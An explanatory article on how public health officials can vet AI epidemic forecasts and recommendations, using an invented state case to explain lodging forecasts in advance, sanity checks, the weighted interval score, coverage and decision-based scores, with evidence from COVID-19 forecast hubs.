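# How public health officials can vet AI recommendations they cannot judge for plausibility

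## Epidemic advice from AI and why officials may be unable to judge it

During an epidemic, public health officials decide whether to cancel operations, close schools, open extra wards or leave things alone, and they usually have to decide before anyone knows how large it will become. For decades they have relied on mathematical models of disease spread. Some of their advice now also comes from artificial intelligence (AI), including programs that learn to forecast from past data and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

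Officials normally start by checking whether advice is plausible, meaning that its content looks reasonable to someone who knows the field. This check is often enough to decide whether to follow the advice. It may not help with AI advice on an epidemic, and officials then need another basis for following the advice or setting it aside.

Epidemic advice from AI comes in three forms. The first is a numerical forecast, which gives the probabilities of future outcomes and can be scored against later data. For example, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found a Google model the best at forecasting hospital admissions for influenza. The second is a scenario projection, which estimates what would happen under certain assumptions, such as a new variant or a school closure. Modelling teams have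 produced these projections for years, and AI has started to write them up. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, to generate narratives from the projections.

A recommendation is advice to act that combines forecasts, claims about what an action would cause, and value judgements, often within one paragraph. In March 2026, Yang, Shan and colleagues proposed in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* that AI agents should watch surveillance data around the clock, estimate the risk and send decision-makers reports with suggested control measures, under mandatory human oversight. Their proposal is a concept, illustrated with a hypothetical outbreak, but an official can already ask an ordinary chatbot which control measures to take.

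Research on these uses is uneven. In *Large Language Models at Population Scale*, Tang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 192 papers on language models in public health. Only 18 were on forecasting and epidemic modelling, while more than half dealt with spotting health threats or with health information and misinformation.

A single AI report can also combine these forms. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a platform that combines a language model's assessment of the evidence with a pool of forecasting models, then generates a structured report. In a case study on cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the platform used twelve weeks of case counts to forecast the next four. Its forecast showed the rise before the official outbreak notice, while the comparison methods stayed near the earlier level. One outbreak is weak evidence of accuracy. The format matters more for an official, because the report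 presents a number and prose together, and the prose may claim much more than the number supports.

### Who uses AI in public health now

CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* describes a survey of field epidemiology fellows, who learn outbreak investigation on the job. A team led from the Public Health Agency of Canada invited 220 fellows from the Canadian, European and US programmes in late 2024 and published the results in July 2026. Of the 105 who answered, 66% used AI in their work. The share was 89% in the European programme and 54% in each of the other two. Among the users, 42% used AI weekly and 30% daily. They mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for help with code, with 91% using AI to fix coding errors and 75% to write code. Only a fifth of all respondents had received any training in AI, and 47% knew of a policy or guideline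 at their institution.

More than half of the fellows invited to the survey did not answer, and those who use AI may have been more likely to respond. The answers are also two years old, so use today is probably higher. The survey shows that people who analyse epidemics use AI for tasks such as fixing scripts, but it does not show that AI advises health ministers or shapes policy. Guidance has begun to appear. *Annex 17. Do's and Don'ts*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), calls for clear boundaries on fellows' use of generative AI, and a training resource, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)*, came out in August 2026.

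Agencies are also testing AI on the scattered bulletins and news items from which epidemiologists often learn of outbreaks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested language models on such material, and *The Digital Health Perspectives*, which it published in July 2026, covers models that extract outbreak information from sources such as the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News. Several models together were more reliable than single ones, but the centre also lists hallucination (the invention of facts), opacity and slow updating of knowledge among the limits. A month later, the centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) summarised exploratory research in which AI helped to compile such information faster than manual review.

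How much time AI saves is unclear. Müller (2026) reports in *AI in healthcare* that AI cut the time for a situation report from a day to an hour in Africa's fight against Ebola. A small randomised trial in Japan, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller saving. Its five reviewers took an average of 27.5 minutes to extract data from papers on mpox with a language model's summary, and 34.5 minutes without one. After adjustment for reviewer and paper, the saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. With only 20 tasks, the trial could not rule out that the tool saved no time.

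Published accounts of AI in everyday public health work are even scarcer. Harrison and Evans (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records on uses outside outbreaks and included eight reports. Only one was about forecasting, and it dealt with demand for health services. Most of the eight did not robustly evaluate effectiveness. In a commentary covered by CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that agencies are adopting AI haphazardly and without adequate vetting, and the eight reports offer little evidence against that claim.

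### An invented case and the terms it needs

In an invented example, a state had 400 hospital admissions from an epidemic last week, and its hospitals can handle 1,000 a week. In a single output, an AI gives the health department two recommendations. The first is to keep elective surgery running, because the AI predicts that weekly admissions will be 900 in two weeks, with a 50% interval of 850 to 950 and a 95% interval of 780 to 1,020. The second is to close schools for four weeks, which it predicts will cut the peak by 30%.

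The ranges are prediction intervals, which are said to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Here, the forecast gives a 95% chance of between 780 and 1,020 admissions. The upper end is more than the hospitals can handle. If the remaining 5% is split evenly above and below the range, as is usual, the forecast implies a 2.5% chance of more than 1,020 admissions and a somewhat larger chance of more than 1,000.

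Going from 400 to 900 in two weeks means growing by half each week (400, 600, 900). Epidemiologists relate such growth to the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. The epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The speed also depends on how long an infection takes to pass from one person to the next. If that always takes five days, growth by half each week corresponds to a reproduction number of about 1.3 (1.5 to the power 5/7). If it always takes ten days, the reproduction number is about 1.8.

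The figure of 400 may itself be unreliable because of reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. If one admission in ten reaches the database more than a week late, a week with 400 admissions will at first show only 360, and a slowly growing epidemic can look as if it has levelled off.

The figure of 900 admissions is a forecast, so the state can check it by waiting two weeks and counting. It would have been a scenario projection if the output had given 900 admissions on the condition that schools stay open and nobody changes their behaviour. A count of 700 would not refute that projection if people had started to stay at home. The advice in the case does not specify whether the forecast is for open or closed schools.

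An ensemble combines several forecasts into one, for instance by taking their middle value. A forecast hub is a public system that collects forecasts in one format before anyone knows the outcome, then combines and scores them.

### Why a plausibility check can fail

An experienced epidemiologist would compare the 900 with recent weeks, past epidemics and colleagues' expectations. This comparison is sensible, but it can go wrong in several ways.

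People tend to extend a curve as a straight line. If weekly admissions go from 400 to 600, a straight line gives 800 and then 1,000, while growth of 50% a week gives 900, then 1,350, then 2,025. An official who thinks in straight lines may find the forecast of 900 a little high, and one who compares it only with the limit of 1,000 may find it reassuring. Both are likely to miss that, at the same rate of growth, admissions would pass the limit one week after the forecast ends, which matters a good deal for the advice on surgery.

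When a pathogen is new, experience with other diseases may mislead officials, and the published literature is a weaker check than it looks. *EpiLens* (Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti, 2026) used a language model to label research papers on several pathogens. The model classed 53% of the papers linked to estimates of reproduction numbers as model-based, against 15% of those linked to estimates of the risk of death (human labellers put the shares at 62% and 24%). So an official who checks an AI forecast against a published reproduction number will often be comparing one model with another, which has some value but does not test the forecast against observation.

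Officials may also be unable to check the reasoning behind a recommendation. A forecasting model that has learned its settings from data may offer no argument that a reader could follow. A language model does offer an argument, sometimes pages long, but it may not reflect the process that produced the model's numbers. Tang and colleagues point out that current language models have no native representation of transmission parameters or of compartmental models, which epidemiologists use to divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Unless the system has run a separate simulation, a confident paragraph about transmission may read like the result of a calculation when none was done.

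Checking even a traceable argument takes time, and admissions that grow by half each week double in about twelve days. Perri and colleagues warn that a fabricated or misattributed finding can pass into surveillance summaries, resource allocation and policy before anyone has much chance to catch it, and they call an unverifiable output in this setting "a direct risk". Their remedy is software that links each output to the passages behind it. This helps officials check claims about what researchers have found, but no passage can confirm a forecast of admissions in two weeks.

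Correct advice can also look wrong. Vaccinating only a modest share of children against rubella can increase the number of babies born with damage from the virus. Vaccination slows the spread, so unvaccinated girls catch the virus later, and more of them catch it while pregnant. This happened in Greece in 1993, after years of low coverage. An official who relied on common sense to dismiss a warning about this would have made a serious mistake.

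Experts can still spot gross errors by looking at the output. If it had forecast 90,000 admissions in two weeks, any epidemiologist would rightly have rejected it. But the forecast of 900 could be right or badly wrong, and it looks much the same either way. When we say that nobody can check the plausibility of such advice, we mean that nobody the official can consult can tell from its content, in the time available, whether it is sound. The advice may still be correct, and there may be other ways to test it.

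### Not checkable now, and never checkable

Officials can check some claims simply by waiting. Nobody can check the forecast of 900 today, but the state will have the actual count in two weeks, plus the reporting delay. If someone kept the AI's earlier forecasts, the state can score those immediately.

The state cannot check the 30% against a count of admissions, as it can a forecast. Suppose it closes its schools and admissions peak at 1,400 a week. If the closure cut the peak by 30%, the peak with open schools would have been 2,000. But that peak might have been 1,500, in which case the closure cut it by 7%. The count of 1,400 is consistent with both, and waiting will not settle the question, because nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened with the schools open. If the state keeps them open instead, it never observes the peak with closure. Evidence from other places and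 earlier closures can make the 30% more or less believable.

The advice on schools also depends on whether fewer hospital admissions justify four weeks without school, which no data could settle.

### COVID-19 models as a precedent

Officials were in a similar position in 2020, when they received model results about a new virus from calculations that few of them could follow, and often had days to act. Research teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the CDC, and a European hub followed in 2021. Because the teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, anyone can check how accurate they were. The forecasts were good in some periods and poor in others, and that record is a better guide to the models than anyone's impression of them at the time.

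The likeness is closest for numerical forecasts. An interval of 780 to 1,020 can go into the same table whether a neural network or an epidemiologist produced it, and it can be scored without access to the method. Some of the COVID-19 teams used machine learning.

Written advice from a language model is much less like the output of the COVID-19 models. Those models came from named teams that stated their assumptions, so an official who doubted a result could call the team and ask what the model assumed about contacts between children. A language model may give a different answer if the official words the question differently, and its developer may replace it in the middle of an epidemic. It will list assumptions on request, but they may not be the ones it used to produce the number.

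Few of the COVID-19 teams gave free-form advice, either. They sent the hubs numbers, each with a place and a date, and advisers and ministers still made the decision about schools. The invented state has a text that combines a forecast, a decision about surgery and a claim about schools. Before any of the hubs' methods can apply to it, somebody has to extract the forecast of 900 and write down which admissions, in which week, would count as a miss.

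## Turning advice into testable claims and scoring them

The AI's two pieces of advice in the invented case contain four claims. The advice to keep elective surgery running rests on a forecast (900 admissions per week two weeks from now, with its intervals) and on a judgement that the surgery is worth the risk of running out of beds. The advice to close schools rests on a causal claim, that closure will cut the peak by 30%, and on a judgement that a lower peak is worth four weeks without lessons. Someone in the health department should write down each claim separately before anyone debates the advice.

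A two-week test can check only the forecast. If a department doesn't separate the four claims, success on one can make the rest seem more credible. After seeing the forecast of 900 admissions come true, the department may well feel surer of the 30%, although the admissions count is no evidence for it.

Since the AI did not say whether its 900 admissions assume open or closed schools, the department should ask it for a forecast rather than a scenario projection. This is reasonable for a two-week horizon if infections take a week or more to lead to hospital admission, because a decision about schools today would then have little effect on the count. It could have a large effect on later counts. For this reason, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead. Most of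 the models in the study did not account for future policy changes, so their longer-range outputs were in effect projections with all measures unchanged.

The target also has to be something people count. Nobody observes the reproduction number directly, so the usual scoring rules cannot assess a forecast that it will fall to 1.1, as *Refining epidemiological forecasts with simple scoring rules* points out. The department should ask for a forecast of the hospital admissions that would follow from that fall.

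Much of what a language model writes will be too vague to test. For example, "Pressure on hospitals is likely to increase" has no number, place or date, so no count could contradict it. An official can ask the AI for a number but should not supply one, because that would test the official's interpretation of the advice.

### Lodging the forecast before the outcome

A forecast retrieved from a chat log after the event is poor evidence, because the AI may have given several answers and people tend to keep the one that came true. Lodging a forecast means storing it with a time stamp before the outcome occurs, where neither the supplier nor anyone who favours the tool can change it. Bracher and Wolffram's team make the related point that tests on past data often overstate performance. Even when researchers imitate the delays and gaps of real-time data, they keep some benefit of hindsight.

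The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers a format that a health department could copy almost unchanged. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the seven columns in each submitted file: the forecast date, the target, the end date of the target period, the place, the type of prediction, the quantile and the value. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a given probability of not exceeding. For deaths and hospital admissions, teams could submit 23 quantiles, at 1%, 2.5%, 5%, then every five points up to 95%, then 97.5% and 99%. Together these make a median and 11 prediction intervals. For cases, the hub took only seven quantiles because it also collected those forecasts for more than 3,000 counties.

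The hub did not ask for model code or set conditions on a team's methods or background. It rejected files for formatting errors but never for their values. But teams had to submit within two days of the date on their forecast, and from early 2021 the hub stopped accepting late files, except from teams that had found a bug or had just joined. A team correcting a bug had to affirm that it had used only data available at the original date, and the old version stayed in the archive.

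For the invented state, the lodged record could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | Monday, using data up to the day before |
| Target | New hospital admissions with the disease in one week |
| Week | Sunday to Saturday, ending 12 days after the forecast |
| Place | The whole state |
| Data source | The state's admissions database, with a named substitute |
| Version of the data | The count as it stands two weeks after the week ends |
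| Quantiles | 2.5%: 780; 25%: 850; 50%: 900; 75%: 950; 97.5%: 1,020 |
| Rivals | An ensemble and a baseline, lodged the same day |
| Measures | WIS, relative WIS and coverage |
| System | Name and version of the AI, and the full text of the question |

Each of these entries prevents a later argument, though some may look pedantic. For example, "in two weeks" is ambiguous. In the German and Polish study, a forecast "two weeks ahead" referred to a week that ended only twelve days after the forecast, but an official might take the phrase to mean the week that starts in fourteen days. If admissions grow by half each week, that later week would bring 1,350 admissions, and the same AI would look good or badly wrong depending on which week was meant.

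The department should ask the AI for more than the five quantiles it gave. The hospitals' limit of 1,000 lies between the AI's 75% and 97.5% quantiles, so the forecast chance of exceeding it could be anything from 2.5% to 25%. Adding quantiles at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% would let an official narrow that chance to a range of at most five percentage points.

Revised data cause the most trouble. Suppose the true number of admissions is 920, but one in ten reaches the database late, so the first count is 828. The AI's score, by the method set out below, would be 36 on the first count and 16 on the final one. To avoid this, the state can fix in advance which version of the data will count, as in the table. Or it can define the target by the date on which hospitals report an admission, so that late reports count towards a later week and earlier figures don't change. The German and Polish study defined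 its targets by reporting date. This made the figures more stable, but large backlogs could still distort them. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record. Three weeks later, the ECDC stopped publishing the daily data that the study had named as its main source, and the team had to use national figures for the rest of the study. For that reason, it is worth naming a substitute source in advance.

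The same study is a good model for fixing the evaluation rules in advance, as well as the forecasts. The team publicly registered a protocol on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. It named the main measure (WIS), the main data source, the official ensemble and the treatment of missing forecasts. The protocol contained only one baseline. The team later added two more and reported doing so, which is about all one can expect when a plan proves inadequate.

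*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a guideline on what should accompany a forecast. The 46 specialists consulted rated possible items for importance, and the final checklist has 19. Researchers should state the purpose and targets of the forecast, whether they made it in real time or on past data, where the data came from and how they processed them, and the type of model and its assumptions. They should also justify the forecast horizon, compare the results with a benchmark, explain the uncertainty in plain language, describe the weaknesses and attach a time-stamped version number. If they cannot share the code, they should say why.

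The invented output would do poorly on this list. It gives a target and some uncertainty, but no data source, benchmark, assumptions or weaknesses. The department can send the list back as questions. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, turned the guideline into a grading scale with nine criteria worth up to two points each. I would be wary of grading an AI this way. EPIFORGE is a reporting standard and explicitly does not cover how to forecast. A language model can produce a fluent paragraph under every heading, so it could get full marks for a report that is complete but inaccurate.

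### Checks that need no insight into the reasoning

While the department waits for the outcome, it can run some checks on the numbers, the simplest of which test their logic. A 50% interval must lie inside the 95% interval, and counts cannot be negative. A forecast of next week's admissions must also agree with a forecast of the running total, since the second is the first plus the known total to date. Some of the human teams in Germany and Poland failed this last test because the hub's system did not enforce it. The department can easily apply it to a language model by asking for the two forecasts in separate sessions and checking that they differ by the known total.

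Other checks compare the forecast with the past. Nagraj, Benefield and colleagues (2025), in *PLANES*, present a free software package, rplanes, that runs seven of them and raises a flag for each one that fails:

- a jump from one week to the next that is larger than any in the record
- a prediction interval for the first week ahead that leaves out the latest observed value
- intervals that get narrower further into the future
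- the same value repeated more often than ever before
- a sudden change of trend
- a curve whose shape has no precedent in the record
- a zero where the record has none

These checks don't require an expert who understands the forecast, so officials can use them where an ordinary plausibility check fails. But they rely on the future resembling the past, which can mislead in a growing epidemic. If admissions in the invented state grew by half each week until they reached 400, the largest earlier weekly jump would be 133. At the same growth rate, admissions would rise by 200 next week and 300 the week after. The software would flag a sound forecast of that growth but not a forecast that admissions will stay at 400.

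Nagraj and colleagues tested the checks on 29,488 influenza forecasts from the 2022–23 season in the United States. About 40% raised no flag and another 40% raised one, and these two groups were about equally accurate. Among forecasts with two or more flags, the typical error grew with each additional flag. But the correlation between flags and error in this group was only 0.27, so the number of flags accounts for about 7% of the variation in error. The share of forecasts with two or more flags ranged from 6% to 19%, depending on which five checks the researchers used.

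Two flags are therefore a reason to have someone review a forecast, but too weak a reason to reject it automatically. The following season, the developers set aside their own flagged forecasts for review. The hub team in Germany and Poland excluded some forecasts from its ensembles because the numbers had an implausible order of magnitude or almost no uncertainty, but adding them back afterwards hardly changed the ensembles' performance. The checks also need a trustworthy record for comparison, which a new disease lacks in its first weeks. They are probably most useful for catching gross faults, such as a model that has read the wrong column.

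### The weighted interval score, worked through

Once the count is in, the department needs to compare it with a set of intervals. Epidemic forecasters mostly use the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the field's de facto standard. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works.

It starts from the score for a single interval. Call the lower end l, the upper end u and the observed count y. Let α be the probability that the interval leaves out, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval. Then:

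Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

If the count falls inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score is just the interval's width. If it falls outside, the score also includes a penalty for each admission of distance, which is 4 for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval because the forecaster claimed more confidence.

The weighted interval score combines the interval scores with the error of the median, m. With K intervals, it is:

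WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] ÷ (K + ½)

Here ISₖ is the score of interval k, and the sum runs over all K intervals. The hubs use 11 intervals, so they divide by 11.5. The invented state uses two, so its score is half the error of the median, plus 0.25 times the score of the 50% interval, plus 0.025 times the score of the 95% interval, all divided by 2.5.

Suppose hospitals admit 1,200 people. The AI's median of 900 is off by 300, which contributes 150. Its 50% interval, 850 to 950, is 100 wide and misses by 250, so it scores 100 + 4 × 250 = 1,100 and contributes 275. Its 95% interval, 780 to 1,020, is 240 wide and misses by 180, so it scores 240 + 40 × 180 = 7,440 and contributes 186. The total is 611, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 244.

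A rival ensemble had a median of 800, which is off by 400 and contributes 200. Its 50% interval, 650 to 1,000, is 350 wide and misses the count by 200, which contributes 287.5. Its 95% interval, 400 to 1,500, contains the count, so it is scored only on its width of 1,100, which contributes 27.5. The total is 515 and the WIS is 206.

| Forecaster | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 920 admitted | WIS if 1,200 admitted |
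|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 900 | 850–950 | 780–1,020 | 16 | 244 |
| Ensemble | 800 | 650–1,000 | 400–1,500 | 70 | 206 |
| Baseline | 400 | 330–470 | 200–600 | 430 | 710 |

So at 1,200 the ensemble has the better (lower) score, although its median was further from the truth, because its forecast included the possibility of a much larger number and the AI's did not. At 920 the AI scores much better because its intervals were narrow and in the right place. The AI has the lower score for any count between about 808 and 1,104, and the ensemble does outside that range.

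The score is in the same unit as the data, here admissions, and equals the absolute error when a forecaster gives a single number without a range. Had the AI said only "900", its score at 1,200 admissions would have been 300. The score can also be split into points for interval width and points for missing in a particular direction. Of the AI's 244 points at 1,200, about 12 come from the width of its intervals and 232 from forecasting too low. The ensemble's 206 points split into 46 for width and 160 for forecasting too low. An official who sees this breakdown over several weeks can tell a forecaster that is too vague from one that keeps erring in the same direction.

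Scores are comparable only if they are calculated from the same set of quantiles. The department therefore cannot compare the AI's score of 244, which is based on two intervals, with a hub score based on eleven intervals.

### Why honest probabilities score best

With the interval score, a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by reporting intervals narrower or wider than its own probabilities imply. Suppose it raises the upper end of a 95% interval by one admission. The interval is now one wider, which always adds 1 penalty point. If the count lies above the interval, the miss is also one smaller, which removes 40 points. The change improves the expected score if the chance of such a count is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and worsens it if the chance is less. The best place for the upper end is therefore where the forecaster assigns a 2.5% chance to a higher count, which is what the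 upper end of a 95% interval is supposed to mean. The same argument works for the lower end and for every other interval.

Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Under a proper score, a forecaster that believes the probabilities F cannot expect a better score from reporting any other probabilities G. Many natural ways of scoring forecasts are not proper. If the department counted how often the 95% intervals contained the outcome, a forecaster could give 0 to 100,000 every week and never miss. Until the 2018–19 season, even the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge used a score that gave credit for near misses and was easy to explain but not proper.

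A proper scoring rule encourages honest probabilities only from people who are trying to score well, such as a team of modellers or a developer who tunes a system to the weighted interval score (WIS). It will not improve the calibration of a general chatbot that has no information about the scoring. The department still benefits from using a proper rule, because it will not end up preferring a forecaster whose stated probabilities are distorted.

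WIS also penalises overconfidence fairly lightly. Once the count lies outside all of a forecaster's intervals, each further admission adds exactly one point, however sure the forecaster was. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the penalty is very severe if that probability was near zero. Bracher and Ray's team compare two forecasts for a count that turns out to be 190, one with an average of 60 and a wide spread, the other with an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The second does better on WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better) because it was closer, but the first does better on the logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. In an influenza season that the team re-scored, two models with accurate centres but far too little allowance for extremes did comparatively well on WIS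 and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

This matters for an AI whose main suspected fault is excessive certainty. However, the logarithmic score needs a full probability distribution, and a set of quantiles does not provide one beyond the outermost values. Evaluators usually address this by reporting coverage alongside the weighted interval score (WIS).

### Relative WIS and coverage

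A WIS of 244 means little on its own, because a week that is hard to predict raises every forecaster's score. Relative WIS divides the score by a baseline's score for the same week. At 1,200 admissions, the AI's relative WIS is 244/710, or 0.34, and the ensemble's is 0.29. At 920, they are 0.04 and 0.16. All four figures are below 1, so the AI and the ensemble beat the baseline in both cases.

Comparing many forecasters over many weeks takes another step, because not everyone forecasts every week and those who skipped the hard weeks would look better. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describes the method used for the US hub. For every pair of forecasters, the method divides the first's mean WIS by the second's, using only the weeks for which both made a forecast. A forecaster's score is the geometric mean of its ratios (the M-th root of the product of all M ratios). Dividing this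 score by the baseline's score again sets the baseline to 1. If everyone forecasts every week, the result is the forecaster's mean WIS divided by the baseline's.

How impressive a relative WIS of 0.34 is depends on the baseline. A baseline that carries 400 forward is easy to beat when admissions grow by half each week, but hard to beat when an epidemic has levelled off, as cases in Germany did for about half of the study period. One of the two baselines that the German and Polish team added later continues the most recent rate of growth. In the invented state, such a baseline would have had the same median as the AI, 900, so the AI could have outscored it only through better prediction intervals. It is sensible to register both kinds of baseline. Comparing relative scores across publications also requires checking which baseline each used. *EpiFlow*, for example, used a statistical time-series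 model.

Coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of a forecaster's past intervals that contained the outcome. It should be close to 95% for 95% intervals and 50% for 50% intervals. At 1,200 admissions, the ensemble's 95% interval contains the count, but its 50% interval and both of the AI's intervals miss it. A single week gives a coverage of either 0% or 100% at each interval level, so coverage becomes informative only after a run of forecasts.

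Coverage and WIS can rank models differently, so an official who looks only at coverage may pick the less useful model. In one influenza season, Bracher and Ray's team compared two models whose 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes. The second was worse calibrated by coverage, because its intervals should have missed about one outcome in five and missed none. Yet it had the better WIS, because the two models' intervals were about equally wide and the first incurred larger penalties for misses.

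### Choices that can change the winner

The department has to settle a few more things in advance, because different answers can produce different winners.

Officials scoring forecasts must choose whether to score the counts themselves or their logarithms. If they score the counts, large places and peak weeks dominate the average. Bracher and Ray's team defend this because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although both are off by half. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue that epidemics grow by multiplication, so it often makes more sense to score relative errors. For example, if admissions rise from 400 to 900 in two weeks, they have grown by a factor of 1.5 a week. A forecaster who expected a factor of 1.2 would have forecast 576, and one who expected 1.875 would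 have forecast 1,406. Both are wrong about weekly growth by the same ratio, but the first is off by 324 admissions and the second by 506, so the forecaster who underestimated the epidemic gets a better score. If officials score the logarithms, the two errors are equal.

When Bosse and colleagues scored the European hub's forecasts on the logarithmic scale, the rankings of the models changed. Missing the start of a rise counted more, and missing the fall after a peak counted less. The score is proper on either scale. In the invented case, the ensemble still wins at 1,200 admissions, but narrowly, by 0.21 to 0.23. Bosse and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic scale alongside the natural one. A health department has good reason to do so, since a warning while numbers are still low may be the most useful thing a forecaster can provide.

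Missing forecasts are a less technical problem and easier to abuse. A supplier could withhold forecasts in weeks that look unpredictable, an AI system could fail to run, or an official could not record an embarrassing answer. In the German and Polish study, a missing forecast received the worst score that any other forecaster got for the same target, and the team published no average for a model that had missed more than a third of its forecasts. Under the scoring rule, if the AI had produced nothing in the week with 1,200 admissions, it would have received the baseline's score of 710. The rule is harsh on honest technical failures, but that seems about right, because an AI that produces no forecasts in difficult weeks is of little use in an epidemic.

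The most important choice is whether to use a general score at all. The weighted interval score (WIS) gives all quantiles equal weight. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that this weighting was chosen for mathematical convenience (it approximates an older score for complete distributions), not with any public health decision in mind.

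Suppose a hospital network must decide how many beds to reserve. Each reserved bed costs C, and each patient without a bed causes a loss of L. The best number to reserve is the quantile of forecast admissions at probability 1 − C/L. If C is 1 and L is 40, this is the 97.5% quantile, which is 1,020 beds according to the AI and 1,500 according to the ensemble. With 920 admissions, following the AI costs 1,020 and following the ensemble costs 1,500. With 1,200 admissions, following the AI costs 8,220 (1,020 for the beds and 7,200 for the 180 patients without one), while following the ensemble still costs 1,500. If these were the only two possible outcomes, following the ensemble would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of 1,200 admissions was more than 1 in 15. WIS in effect averages over many such decisions with different costs, so a department that knows its own costs can do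 better by scoring the quantile it will actually use.

Gerding and colleagues' own proposal, the allocation score, applies to decisions that divide a fixed supply among several places. One first finds the division that would minimise expected unmet need if the forecast were right. This division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough. The score is the amount of need that went unmet under that division but that perfect foresight could have met. In their example, 10 units are shared between two places with expected needs of 1 and 4 and a particular shape of distribution. The forecast implies a split of 2 and 8. The actual needs are 1 and 10, so 2 units of need go unmet. Perfect foresight would have left 1 unmet, so the score is 1. A forecast with both expected needs twice as large leads to the same split and gets the same score. Only the proportions matter for this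 decision, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the overall level without doing any harm.

The researchers then applied the score to real COVID-19 forecasts from the winter of 2021–22, with an imaginary stock of 15,000 units to divide among the US states. For 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best average WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the outcome in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The CU-select model forecast too low almost everywhere but had the best allocation score, because it got the proportions between states roughly right. Over 13 weeks the two rankings were broadly similar. On average, the hub's main ensemble did better than dividing the stock by population, which requires no forecast,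 but no individual model did.

This analysis was illustrative and did not follow any real allocation. The forecasters did not know they would be scored this way, and applying such a score after the fact is not proper in the technical sense. The allocation score also leaves out fairness and works only for resources that do not alter the course of the epidemic, such as beds or oxygen. Vaccines would need a different method. An earlier proposal, the weighted contextual interval score of Marshall and colleagues, adapts WIS to account for usefulness. Gerding and colleagues describe its motivation as informal and note that Marshall's team did not derive it from a decision.

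For a single state, I think the practical course is to keep WIS as the main measure and add one score for the decision the department faces. Hubs and researchers use WIS, so the results can be compared. The department should tell the forecasters about both measures.

### What an average score hides

Suppose the invented state meets the same situation ten times, with the same three forecasts each time. Nine times hospitals admit 920 people, and once they admit 1,200. The AI's average WIS is 39 and the ensemble's is 84. The AI's 95% intervals contain the outcome nine times out of ten, which looks close to the intended 95%. The AI is clearly better on these usual measures, but it gave almost no chance to the one outcome that exceeded the hospitals' limit of 1,000, while the ensemble allowed for it. If the state chose its forecaster by average WIS, it would choose the AI despite its failure in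 the case that mattered most.

The average correctly shows that the AI was more accurate most of the time, but it mainly reflects typical weeks. The department mainly needs to know how accurate the AI was in the dangerous ones, so it should look at the scores week by week, and separately for weeks when admissions were rising, peaking and falling.

Averages over several horizons have a similar weakness. Errors tend to be larger and more variable further ahead, so the four-week forecasts can decide the ranking even when an official is using it to pick a forecaster for next week. The average also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A forecaster that is always too low can have the same average WIS as one that errs equally in both directions, although the first is worse for a hospital manager.

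The score leaves out risks that the forecast format cannot express. The hubs' quantiles stop at 1% and 99%, so they don't show how bad the worst one week in a hundred might be. They also treat each place separately. If an AI gives each of two neighbouring hospitals a 5% chance of running out of beds, the chance that both run out in the same week could be anywhere from zero to 5%. The AI's score would be the same at either extreme, even though patients could go to the other hospital in the first case and neither hospital would have beds for them in the second.

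## How COVID-19 forecasts and ensembles performed

Forecasts of deaths at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub did better against the baseline than forecasts of cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The comparison covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and 55 locations (the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole).

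The hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61. Its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals 53% of the time. Two individual models came close, with scores of 0.63 and 0.64, but no model beat it. Of the 28 models, 18 did better than the baseline, and the worst scored 3.17. The models' 95% intervals contained the reported deaths between 31% and 93% of the time.

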